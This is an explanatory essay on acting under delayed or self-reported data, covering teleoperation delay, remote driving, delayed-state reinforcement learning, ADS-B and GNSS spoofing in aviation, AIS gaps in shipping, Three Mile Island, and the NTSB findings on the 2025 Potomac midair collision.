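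People who handle objects by remote control tend to deal with delay differently. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple handling task with and without a delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators spontaneously adopted what he called a move-and-wait strategy, in which they made a movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one.

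This makes the slowdown predictable, because each wait adds roughly one delay to the total time. A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs four waits will take about 24 seconds when the delay is 3.5 seconds.

Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with a mechanical arm that followed the operator's arm and hand in six kinds of movement. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a videotape through two recorders, one recording and the other playing back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg.

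They too could do the work by moving and waiting, and their times again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay had the most effect on the final positioning, which took a larger share of the total time than it did without delay. Three subjects is a very small sample, but the agreement with Ferrell's results on such different equipment gives more confidence in the findings.

Moving and waiting works only if the scene stays the same during the wait, which is true of blocks on a table but not of traffic. Another solution, which engineers call supervisory control, is to send the distant machine a goal instead of a stream of movements and let a computer on the spot, which has current data, carry it out. According to a National Academies history of remote operation, supervisory control dates to the later 1960s, after delay had proved troublesome in practice during the Surveyor lunar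 missions.

### Remotely driven and remotely assisted cars

Remote drivers also see the road with a delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric Kia driven remotely over a 5G mobile network. On average, 202 milliseconds passed between the camera capturing a scene and the screen showing it. The network round trip took only 47 milliseconds, so most of the video delay came from other steps, such as image processing.

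The car's response time adds to the delay caused by the age of the picture. In *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) fixed magnets and sensors to the remote driver's steering wheel and to the one in the car, and timed how long the second took to follow the first. The median was between 768 and 931 milliseconds, depending on the test. Most of this delay came from the motor that turns the car's wheel and from the motor's controller. The delay was shorter when the car was moving, because the tires then resist turning less.

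With the video delay, the total is about one second, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels 14 meters in a second. Earlier studies that Provost and colleagues cite recommend keeping the delay below 170 milliseconds and describe remote driving as hard to sustain beyond 400. The tests used one research car in a parking lot, at no more than about 10 kilometers per hour, so the results are weak evidence about commercial systems with better steering motors. They do show that a faster network would hardly have helped this car.

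The 47-millisecond difference between two sets of driving tests in the paper is more likely due to ordinary variation between runs than to the way the researchers synchronized their measuring clocks, which the paper partly blames. Those clocks disagreed by only 0.3 milliseconds on average and had no part in steering the car.

Remote assistance avoids most of the problem because the car drives itself and, when it meets something it can't handle, stops and asks a person for advice. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a workstation for this work under German rules. These rules in effect make move-and-wait compulsory, since the remote person's interventions must never be time-critical and the car must be able to reach a safe state unaided. The 34 participants quickly resolved simulated problems, such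 as a puddle that the car had mistaken for an obstacle, even while doing a memory task. They rated their own situation awareness, which is a weak measure of it, but the design doesn't require them to have an up-to-the-second picture.

### Remembering one's own actions

The driver in the steering example could have stopped the swinging without any newer data. At second 1 the screen shows the vehicle a meter to the right, as it was at second 0. The driver has shifted it a meter to the left since then. It must now be in the center, so the driver should do nothing.

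Control theorists often model a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action taken and chance. Delay breaks this assumption for anyone who relies on the screen alone. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) explains that the next state to appear depends on earlier actions that are still taking effect, not just on the state now visible and the action now chosen.

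The remedy is to treat the last observed state and every action taken since as a single state, called the augmented state. This restores the assumption, and the augmented state is enough to choose the next action. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Bertsekas (1987) with the proof for actions that take effect late, and Altman and Nain (1992) with the proof for observations that arrive late. Older observations add nothing, because the last one already reflects what happened before it.

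The operator still does worse than with no delay, because chance events during the delay remain unknown. The number of cases to consider also grows quickly as the delay lengthens. With five possible actions at each step and a ten-step delay, nearly ten million action sequences can follow each observed state.

If the delay varies, the operator must also know how long it was. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) therefore adds the delays to the state, along with a list of recent actions. An operator who doesn't know the delay can't tell which actions the latest observation already reflects, and may count one twice or leave it out. A misleading age indicator would cause the same errors.

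Observations can also arrive out of order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) describes software that holds a newer state until the older one arrives, such as when it receives the state from step 3 before the one from step 2. This makes the states easier to track, but in the meantime the software acts on older data than the newest it has received.

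All of this assumes that each observation shows the whole state, but usually it shows only part. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) explains that the best action can then depend on everything the operator has seen and done, unless a shorter summary keeps everything relevant to the decision. One such summary is a probability for each possible state. Another is the set of all states that fit the record so far, which suits operators who must guard against the worst case. For an aircraft that might have turned in any direction since its last report, that set is roughly a circle whose radius is the aircraft's speed multiplied by the time since that report.

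### Predictor displays

A predictor display shows the effect of recent commands, so the operator doesn't have to remember them. *Review of Teleoperator Research* (Sheridan, 1984) describes one for a remote arm. The operator's commands go to both the real arm and a computer model of it. The computer draws the model as a line figure over the delayed video, in the position where the video will show the arm one round trip later. The figure responds at once, and if the operator stops moving, the video image catches up with it. A later NASA design, *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay*, replaces the line figure with a solid-looking "phantom" robot, drawn with perspective and lighting.

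Sheridan reports that for delays of 1 to 3 seconds, the display reliably reduced completion times by 50 to 150 percent. A completion time can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the percentages are presumably relative to the shorter time with the display. If so, tasks took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long without it.

The prediction includes only what the operator's commands and the model account for. If a block slips out of the grip, the line figure keeps moving as if the arm still held it, and the operator doesn't find out until the video arrives. A remote driver's predictor can show where the car will be, but not a pedestrian who has just stepped off the curb. An AI agent runs the same risk when it relies on an old tool result about a file that someone else has since changed.

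If the figure and the video still differ once the video has had time to catch up, something unexpected has happened to the arm. Operators can use this mismatch much as grid operators use residuals. However, the check comes one round trip late and doesn't cover objects that the computer never modeled.

### Separation over the ocean

For decades, air traffic controllers worked safely from very old position reports by keeping aircraft farther apart. Ground radar reaches only about 200 to 250 nautical miles out to sea. Beyond that, pilots crossing the North Atlantic traditionally reported their positions by radio every 10 degrees of longitude. At 50 degrees north, that is about 386 nautical miles, or 48 minutes of flight at 480 knots.

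No practical spacing could allow for an error of 386 miles, so controllers project each flight forward along its cleared route at its expected speed. The error then depends on how much the actual speed differs from the expected speed. A difference of 10 knots produces an error of 8 miles in 48 minutes.

The traditional rule requires ten minutes between aircraft on the same track and at the same height. At 480 knots that is 80 miles, compared with the 5 miles usual under radar. Controllers assign both aircraft a speed relative to the speed of sound. Both fly through much the same wind, so an error in the wind forecast shifts them by a similar amount and changes the gap between them little. The wide spacing means that fewer aircraft can use the most efficient routes and heights.

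Newer rules tie the spacing to the age of the data. Many aircraft now report their positions automatically by satellite, at intervals that the control center sets. If the aircraft have suitable navigation and communication equipment, controllers can reduce the spacing to 50 miles when reports come about every half hour, and to 30 miles when they come more often than every 15 minutes. The center can also have an aircraft report immediately if it strays from its route by more than a set distance.

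Since 2019, satellites have also picked up ADS-B broadcasts over the North Atlantic, giving controllers a new position every few seconds. The minimum spacing along a track has fallen to as little as 14 miles, which is still nearly three times the usual distance under radar. Over land, a controller can speak to a pilot directly and get a turn within seconds, but an instruction over the ocean usually travels as a text message or through a radio operator and can take minutes to take effect.

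## Self-reported state: when the thing observed supplies the data

Over the ocean, controllers depend on aircraft to report their own positions. Even a report that is a second old can be wrong, because its accuracy depends on the instrument or person that produced it.

A self-report can convey a measurement, a command or a belief. Suppose a controller has cleared an airliner to 34,000 feet. Its transponder sends the altimeter reading, which is a measurement. Many transponders also send the altitude the crew has set on the autopilot, which is a command. If the pilot tells the controller that the aircraft is level at 34,000 feet, that report conveys a belief. The three usually agree, but the altimeter may be wrong, the aircraft may not have carried out the command, and the pilot may be speaking from memory.

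Self-reports also fail in different ways. The sender may report something false in good faith. Sometimes no report arrives, perhaps because a transmitter has failed or someone has switched it off. A person may give the expected reply without checking, as when a pilot answers "checked" to a checklist item without looking at the instrument. A pilot's "traffic in sight" or an AI agent's statement that it has run the tests can also be a routine answer of this kind. The sender may also knowingly send a false report. The person receiving a false report often can't tell whether it is an honest error, a routine answer or a lie, because the words or numbers are the same.

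### What an ADS-B message contains

*§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, in the online U.S. Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an aircraft to broadcast its position, velocity, identity, length and width. The aircraft must also broadcast two altitudes, one from air pressure and one from satellite navigation, and whether its collision avoidance system has issued an instruction to climb or descend. The pilot enters a few items by hand, including the flight's identification and any emergency, so the broadcast mixes measurements with manually entered data.

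The aircraft may send a position up to 2 seconds after measuring it, but must project that position forward to correct for all but 0.6 seconds of the delay. At 480 knots, it travels about 150 meters in 0.6 seconds.

Other fields describe how good the position is:

| Field | What it describes | U.S. requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy category | How far off the position is likely to be in normal operation | Less than 0.05 nautical miles (93 meters) |
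| Integrity category | The radius of a circle around the reported position that should contain the true one | Less than 0.2 nautical miles (370 meters) |
| Source integrity level | The probability that the position error exceeds that radius | At most 1 in 10 million, per flight hour or per position |
| System design assurance | The probability that a malfunction makes the aircraft send false or misleading information | At most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

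These fields are self-reports too. A GNSS receiver calculates the integrity radius largely from where the satellites are in the sky and how large their errors normally are, and it checks whether the signals agree with one another. Like the uncertainty a Kalman filter reports, the radius depends on the designers' assumptions. One assumption behind the one-in-ten-million figure is that the signals come from satellites. If someone imitates all of them consistently, the receiver can calculate a small radius around the wrong position.

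### How a spoofed aircraft broadcasts a false position

Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming blocks the signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position or gets a poor one, and the integrity category usually drops. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, from which the receiver calculates a false position and often a false time.

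An airliner may have other sources of position, such as an inertial system that tracks its movements from accelerations and rotations. But ADS-B doesn't use them, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers. A spoofed aircraft can therefore broadcast a false position while its inertial system has a nearly correct one. The pressure altitude in the broadcast is still correct, because it comes from a different sensor.

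Most of these aircraft are probably bystanders. Lo, Liu and colleagues, in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, used ADS-B broadcasts to map the false tracks. Near Smolensk in Russia, airliners cruising at about 900 kilometers per hour appeared to circle at about 200. In Myanmar the circles were only 60 to 400 meters across. They infer from the sizes and speeds that the spoofers were aiming at drones, larger ones in Russia than in Myanmar. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) also describes the affected civilian aircraft and ships as likely unintended targets. Wide-area spoofing typically makes a receiver's position jump suddenly, which a basic check would catch, but many receivers now in use lack one.

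The quality fields don't reliably reveal the false position either. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, maps jamming by looking for several aircraft in one area whose integrity category has fallen below 7 on a scale from 0 to 11. This method works for jamming because a jammed receiver generally reports that its position is poor, but it can miss a spoofed receiver, which may report that its position is excellent.

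Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, measured how often this happens around Korea. They searched 607 million ADS-B reports from December 2025 to February 2026 for aircraft whose apparent speed exceeded 650 meters per second, more than twice the speed of an airliner. They then checked each suspect position against the rest of that aircraft's track. This check removed about 94 percent of the 54,309 suspect positions from the five weeks when an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS. Many such false alarms come from clock errors in volunteers' ground receivers, which can make ordinary movement look impossibly fast.

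That left 3,065 abrupt position errors, and in more than 99 percent of them the aircraft was still broadcasting integrity and accuracy values that met the U.S. minimum. This percentage covers only sudden jumps, so it leaves out aircraft that lost their position to jamming. The researchers had no independent measurements of the radio signals and can't prove that spoofing caused the errors, but the timing supports interference as the cause. They found 250 clusters of errors involving several aircraft while the notice was in force, compared with none in the four weeks before it and 19 in the four weeks after.

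A sender can also deceive deliberately, because ADS-B messages carry no proof of who sent them. Someone with a transmitter could broadcast the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist. An airliner whose satellite navigation is being spoofed also broadcasts a false position, but its crew isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### How common jamming and spoofing are

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, received 67 percent more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193 percent more reports of spoofing. But these counts also rise when there are more flights, or when crews get better at recognizing interference and more willing to report it.

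Data that aircraft record automatically provide a rate for jamming. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise. The rate grew by 43 percent from 2023 to 2025, less than the number of jamming reports did, and almost all of the growth came in 2024. The rate measures loss of signal, which can have causes other than jamming. It is of little use for spoofing, for which IATA is still developing a measure.

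Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, report that the number of spoofing events kept increasing through 2025, while the share of flight minutes affected fell between 2024 and 2025. They suggest that spoofing in Israel may have decreased. The two trends are compatible because a new spoofer in a region with little traffic adds an event but few minutes of affected flying.

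Estimates that combine jamming and spoofing are harder to interpret. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes a researcher who runs a tracking service and estimates that around 900 flights a day are affected, a little under 1 percent of the commercial flights that IATA counts worldwide. IATA's own rate is much higher, at 57 signal losses per 1,000 flights, but one flight can have several losses, and the airlines that supply the data may not be typical.

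The interference is widespread. On November 25, 2026, EASA's list of the main regions affected in the previous seven days had 43 entries, from Ankara to Cairo. The effects also outlast the interference. In IATA's data from about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

### What air traffic controllers saw

The CANSO guide includes the 2024 reports from one unnamed control region beside a conflict zone. Controllers there filed 2,653 reports of interference and classified 799 of them as spoofing. In 513 cases they had to give headings to crews who could not navigate by themselves. Fifty aircraft deviated from their clearances, 41 sideways and nine by climbing.

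One of the sideways deviations happened in April 2024, in clear weather. An aircraft cleared to depart eastward over the water turned right instead of left after takeoff, toward high ground and arriving aircraft. The approach controllers noticed the conflict and gave headings that resolved it. If their display had relied on the spoofed ADS-B position alone, it might have shown the departing aircraft in the wrong place.

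In June 2024 an airliner at 37,000 feet, higher than any mountain, received a warning that it was about to hit the ground. The warning system compares the aircraft's GNSS position with a map of the terrain, so false data can set it off anywhere. The crew climbed without clearance while another aircraft was approaching from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. Controllers, helped by an automatic alert, saw that the reported altitude no longer matched the assigned one and told the crew about the other aircraft. The airliner reached 37,400 feet before returning to its level, which left 600 feet between the two levels instead of the required 1,000.

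The controllers could catch this quickly because the altitude on their screens came from air pressure, which the spoofing didn't affect. But a false ground warning can suppress genuine alerts from the aircraft's collision avoidance system, which is the last protection if the controller misses a conflict. CANSO considers these sudden climbs the most serious effect of interference on air traffic control.

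A pilot who has heard many false warnings may ignore later ones, which is unsafe because some will be real. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that false warnings were becoming normal, and another pilot said that crews sometimes switch off the terrain alarm.

In a third case, for about five seconds in August 2024, every aircraft on one sector's screen moved back to an earlier position and two at the edge of the region vanished. Engineers found that interference had affected three of the five radars that fed the display. A radar doesn't need satellites to detect an echo, but these three used GNSS clocks to timestamp each observation. The engineers stopped using the GNSS antennas and ran the radars on their internal clocks, which they synchronized by hand with a ground-based time source.

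This was a common-cause failure. Comparing radar with ADS-B can reveal a spoofed aircraft, but the comparison is less useful if the same interference disrupts the radar. Some other backups have the same weakness. Most multilateration systems, which locate an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches several ground stations, also use GNSS to synchronize the stations' clocks.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

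Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania mistook an indicator of the command sent to a relief valve for a measurement of the valve's position. Early on March 28, 1979, the flow of water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. The relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed. When the pressure fell, the control system sent a signal to close the valve, and a light on the control panel went out. The valve had stuck open, but the operators concluded from the light that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

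The light showed only that the signal had gone to the valve. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The new light could not have revealed a repeat, because it would go out whether the valve closed or stuck open.

The light correctly showed the command, and the valve's position usually matched it, so it was easy to read the light as a position indicator. Command and position differed only when the valve failed, which was the one time the operators needed to know the position.

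Other instruments gave clues. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the operators attributed the heat to a leak in the valve that predated the accident. They also took a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, to mean that the system had too much water. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core eventually melted. The President's Commission also blames their training, which had not specifically covered the dangers of water in the core reaching its boiling point. The light contributed to their confusion but did not cause the accident by itself.

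U.S. regulators afterwards required plants to indicate the position of relief valves directly, for example with a sensor on the valve or one that detects flow in the pipe beyond it. A sensor can also fail, but it at least responds to the valve. The command signal is still worth displaying beside the sensor reading, so that when a valve is open and should be closed, operators can tell whether the valve failed to respond to a close signal or the controls failed to send one.

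### Ships that stop reporting

Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which is much like ADS-B. International rules require it on most large ships and on passenger ships. The position, course and speed normally come from instruments, but the crew enters the destination and the ship's status, such as "at anchor" or "under way," by hand. If nobody updates the status when the ship sails, AIS keeps broadcasting "at anchor."

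Crews can also switch AIS off. The rules allow this when the captain believes broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example where pirates might use the signal to find it. Some crews do it to hide illegal fishing or a cargo of sanctioned oil. Some tankers have instead broadcast false positions, so that they appeared to be waiting in one place while they loaded oil in another. A false track hides a ship better than a gap in the signal, because a gap may attract attention.

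How much an operator can learn from a missing report depends on how likely the ship would be to report if it were there. Suppose a patrol thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain boat is fishing in a closed area. If a boat there would appear on AIS 95 percent of the time, its absence from the screen lowers the chance to about 5 percent. But if a boat fishing there illegally, the kind the patrol most wants to find, would switch off its AIS 80 percent of the time, the patrol learns very little from the empty screen, because the chance only falls to 44 percent.

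In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared satellite images with AIS broadcasts and estimated that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. Many of those crews were not trying to hide. Some fishing vessels don't have to carry AIS, and receivers miss some broadcasts.

Lo and colleagues had to explain such gaps when they studied ships near the Polish port of Gdynia. A missing position could mean that jamming had disabled the ship's GPS, or that the shore station had not received the broadcast. To tell which, they looked for other AIS messages from the same ship. If those were still arriving, the radio link was working and the fault was probably in the ship's navigation. They also checked whether the station had received positions from other ships in the same place. One ship entering the port sent no new positions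 for half of its route and then appeared to jump into the harbor. It had sent many reports from almost the same spot, so its equipment may have kept transmitting an old position.

The same researchers found a gap in their record of spoofing on the border between India and Pakistan in late April and early May 2025, when the two countries were fighting in the air. Spoofing probably continued, but airliners were avoiding the area, so none were there to broadcast false positions.

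Statistics that rely on people to report problems also undercount them when people stay silent. On November 9, 2026, about 80 aircraft lost GPS for some 20 minutes over the southern North Sea and nearby countries, according to Hexbird's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026). A second tracking service counted around fifty, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), but only seven crews bound for Amsterdam reported trouble. The interference extended over Belgium, yet the Belgian air traffic service received no reports that day, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). A public map of daily interference also stayed green.

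EASA's guidance lets airlines leave jamming unreported if it had no effect on safety, because the reports had become a burden and ADS-B data show the trend more completely. EASA still asks airlines to report all spoofing. The number of jamming reports could therefore fall in future simply because airlines have stopped sending them.

### What only a self-report can provide

Radar avoids many of these problems, but it can't replace self-reports. It doesn't reach across an ocean, where closer spacing between aircraft depends on ADS-B reports received by satellite. ADS-B ground stations also cost much less than radars, so a country can put them in remote or mountainous areas where a radar would be too expensive.

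Self-reported positions are usually more precise as well. If a radar's bearing is wrong by a tenth of a degree, an aircraft 200 nautical miles away appears about 650 meters from its true position, and the error grows with distance. The U.S. requires ADS-B positions to be accurate to within 93 meters at any distance from the ground station. An airborne aircraft must broadcast at least once a second, while a long-range radar observes it about every 12 seconds. Because the aircraft also sends its velocity, a turn shows up sooner.

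Some information can come only from the aircraft. The crew can set a code to report a lost radio or a hijacking, neither of which a sensor on the ground can detect. If the collision avoidance system issues an instruction to climb, the broadcast can alert the controller that the aircraft is about to leave its assigned altitude.

Mode S, a newer form of secondary radar, can also request the altitude that the crew has selected. This let controllers in CANSO's region see what two crews intended when false ground warnings interrupted their approaches. Both aircraft climbed without clearance at more than 4,000 feet per minute. The first crew selected 6,000 feet, so controllers could tell during the climb roughly where it would end. But a selected altitude is a command to the aircraft, and both aircraft climbed past theirs, the first by 500 feet and the second by 900. If a controller had kept another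 aircraft the usual 1,000 feet above the second crew's selected altitude, the two would have been only 100 feet apart vertically.

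## The 2025 Washington midair collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter's crew were probably reading an altitude lower than their true one, and the controller was relying on the crew's report that they could see the airliner. Neither crew received other data that might have warned them.

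The airliner, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was a CRJ700 jet arriving from Wichita. It was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, because he needed gaps between arrivals for departing aircraft. This meant the airliner had to swing out to the right and come back across the river from the southeast. The helicopter, a Black Hawk with the call sign PAT25, was flying south along the river's east bank on a charted helicopter route, which the approach to runway 33 crosses. One of its pilots was taking an annual flying test with night vision goggles, while an instructor pilot handled the radio. The controller spoke to the two crews on separate frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other's transmissions.

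The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, gives this sequence for the last two minutes:

| Time before the collision (min:sec) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:57 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about a CRJ at 1,200 feet, just south of the Wilson Bridge, circling to runway 33. The word "circling" does not come through in the helicopter. The instructor replies that the traffic is in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves. The aircraft are 6.5 nautical miles apart. |
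| 0:30 | The airliner is turning left to line up with runway 33. |
| 0:26 | A conflict alert starts in the control tower. |
| 0:20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the CRJ in sight. |
| 0:19 | The airliner's collision avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic." |
| 0:17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the CRJ. One of the helicopter's pilots presses a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks the words "pass behind." |
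| 0:15 | The instructor says that an aircraft is in sight and again asks for visual separation. The controller approves it. |
| 0:06 | The instructor asks the pilot to move left. |
| 0:01 | The airliner's crew pull up sharply. |

### An altitude about 100 feet too low

The helicopter route had a published maximum altitude of 200 feet above sea level near the airport, but the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew's altimeters probably showed about 100 feet less than the true altitude. With a reading of roughly 180 feet, the crew would have thought they were under the limit.

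A barometric altimeter measures outside air pressure and converts it to an altitude, so the pilot reads an estimate. Several errors that the rules allow had added up in the helicopter's altimeter readings, though investigators found no wear that would have stopped the altimeters from working normally. The instrument itself can be slightly off and still pass the Army's yearly ground test, which allows an error of 30 feet at a simulated altitude of 500 feet. Air flowing over the fuselage and down from the rotor also disturbs the pressure at the sensors, and the external fuel tanks this helicopter carried on wing-like supports disturb it further. Together these errors can exceed 100 feet on a helicopter that has passed every check, and investigators found the same 100-foot discrepancy on three others from the same battalion.

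The routine checks could not have caught the part of the error caused by airflow, because mechanics and pilots do them on the ground with the rotor stopped. The manufacturer's flight tests had shown larger errors with the supports fitted, but the Army's manual for pilots had no correction for those errors.

The controller's screen could not have corrected the error either, because the altimeter on the instructor's side also supplied the altitude that the transponder sent to the ground, in steps of 100 feet. The controller therefore received a self-report of the same faulty estimate.

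The helicopter's instrument panel also had an independent source of height, a radar altimeter, which times radio waves reflected from the surface below. Over a river close to sea level, its reading should nearly match the altitude above sea level. The last value it recorded was 278 feet. Comparing the two instruments could have revealed the problem, but the pilots were flying low at night in gusty wind and had little attention to spare. About four minutes before the collision, the pilot had called out 300 feet and the instructor had answered with 400, but they continued their descent.

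The route left almost no room for such errors. Under Army procedures, crews were to stay at least 100 feet above the ground, which left a band of only 100 feet below the maximum. Army and civilian standards also allow pilots to deviate by 100 feet either way from the altitude they are trying to hold. Of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route from January 2024 through January 2025, 260 exceeded its altitude limits at some point. Military aircraft made up about 79 percent of the helicopter tracks in the data, but the data do not show how many of the 260 were Army flights.

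The route would have been unsafe even with a correct altimeter, though one might have prevented this collision. A helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path to runway 33, and the gap shrinks farther out over the water. In August 2025 the Army told pilots of these helicopters to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude, a margin that covers only half of a 100-foot error.

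### "Traffic in sight"

Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft is responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. Otherwise, the rules around this airport require 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically between a helicopter and an airliner. Once the controller approved visual separation, keeping the aircraft apart depended on the pilot's own report of seeing the other aircraft, which nobody in the tower could check, rather than on a distance the controller could see on radar.

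The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the airliner when first reporting it in sight. The crew died, so the evidence is circumstantial, but there is a lot of it. Five airplanes were approaching from the south, 3 to 20 miles away, and from the helicopter they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights. Investigators who later watched similar traffic through night vision goggles had trouble telling which airplane was nearest the bridge. Yet the instructor answered almost at once and never pointed the airliner out to the other pilot, although the crew had discussed other traffic at length earlier in the flight.

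The instructor was also busy. In the 47 seconds before the controller's call, the instructor made a position report, coached the pilot on the pedals, started a turn, corrected the altitude and pointed out a crane. The airliner was too far away to be an immediate danger, and asking for visual separation was the usual way to get through the airspace without delay. Another Army instructor told investigators that they sometimes replied to such calls before seeing the traffic if they knew it was distant.

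The NTSB also thinks the instructor probably picked out the wrong light. This fits the instructor's final instruction to the pilot, which was to come left, guessing that this was why the controller had asked the question. Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from airplanes bound for runway 1, but the airliner was coming from the left. So the instructor very likely meant what they said but was wrong about which aircraft it was.

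The instructor had good reason to expect traffic on the right. In the year before the accident, only 5 to 7 percent of airplanes landing toward the north had used runway 33, and some of the battalion's pilots had never met one there while on this route. The controller did name runway 33, but without the word "circling" the instructor would have had to work out that the airliner was going to cross the helicopter's path. The NTSB attributes the poor search partly to expectation bias, the tendency to look for what one expects and overlook signs that the situation is different. By the last half minute, seeing the airliner would have meant turning to look outside the goggles' narrow field of view, at a light that hardly moved against the lights of the city. (An aircraft on a collision course stays in nearly the same place in the window.)

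In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony that includes the report's analysis, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, explained that the controller expected the helicopter to stay clear because its crew had said they could see the airliner. Visual separation had worked so many times that a failure was hard to notice, particularly under a heavy workload. When the conflict alert sounded, the crew's self-report was about a minute and a half old.

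Some controllers at the airport had come to expect helicopter crews to report seeing arriving airplanes. In November 2024, auditors heard controllers tell arriving pilots that a helicopter crew had them in sight before the crew had said so.

The reply may even have reassured the airliner's crew. They could not hear the helicopter's transmissions, but they could hear the controller tell it to pass behind a CRJ and then approve visual separation. If they were listening, they had reason to think that the helicopter's crew could see them and would keep away. The cockpit recording does not establish whether they noticed the controller's calls.

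A more specific exchange would have been easier to check. If the controller had said that the airliner was at the helicopter's ten o'clock, the instructor would have known where to look. The instructor replied that the traffic was in sight but didn't say where, so the controller had no position to compare with the radar.

### A broadcast that nobody missed

The helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B. It was exempt from doing so because the military considered its route sensitive. But its crew probably believed it was broadcasting. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched on the transponder mode that should also have started ADS-B. The NTSB thinks they did this to be more visible near the airport, although Army procedures prohibited changing modes in flight.

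The switch had no effect on ADS-B. Investigators found the transponder's ADS-B function turned off and its time source set to code 153 instead of 059. The FAA had no ADS-B data from the helicopter after mechanics installed the transponder in spring 2023, so at least one of these settings had probably been wrong since then. The check required after installation should have caught the problem.

Seven more of the battalion's 25 helicopters had broadcast normally after getting the same transponder, then stopped between May and December 2023. Their ADS-B function was on, but they had the same wrong time source setting. Correcting it restored the broadcasts. The Army had no recurring check for the fault, and since a military helicopter may have permission not to broadcast, the missing broadcasts would not have looked suspicious.

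The missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, according to the NTSB. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, and an ADS-B signal would have made little difference to the timing of the controller's alert. The airliner could not have used the signal either, because it had no ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts.

### What the pilots could have heard

The airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS II, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. It can issue a traffic advisory, which warns of another aircraft, or an instruction to climb or descend. The crew got only the advisory, 19 seconds before the collision. The airliner was at about 450 feet, and TCAS II withholds instructions when a descending airplane is below 900 feet, largely to avoid nuisance commands near airports.

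An FAA circular estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognize the danger, decide what to do and get the airplane to respond. That left the pilots between six and seven seconds after the spoken warning to find the helicopter. Both were busy lining up with the runway, the warning did not include the helicopter's direction, and for the next nine seconds the helicopter blended into the city lights. The airline had also trained its crews not to maneuver based on an advisory alone.

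The NTSB simulated the alerts that an ADS-B In traffic display would have given the airliner's crew. The first alert, 59 seconds before the collision, would have announced traffic straight ahead, low, three miles away and descending. The second would have come at 35 seconds. The system would have worked even though the helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position, because ground stations relay the radar positions of aircraft that don't broadcast their own. The crew might still not have spotted the helicopter against the lights, but they would have had time to ask the controller about it or abandon the landing. No ADS-B In product was approved for this type of airliner at the time.

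The helicopter had no built-in traffic display, but its pilots had tablets with an app that could show the airliner's ADS-B broadcasts. In the simulation, the app produced a warning 48 seconds before the collision that gave the airliner's direction, distance and relative height. The tablets therefore probably had data that would have contradicted the instructor's understanding of the situation, but the crew almost certainly never saw or heard it. Pilots in the battalion strapped the tablets to their thighs and told investigators that low flying on these routes was too demanding for them to look down. Their helmets couldn't receive the tablet's sound, and the cabin was too loud to hear it otherwise.

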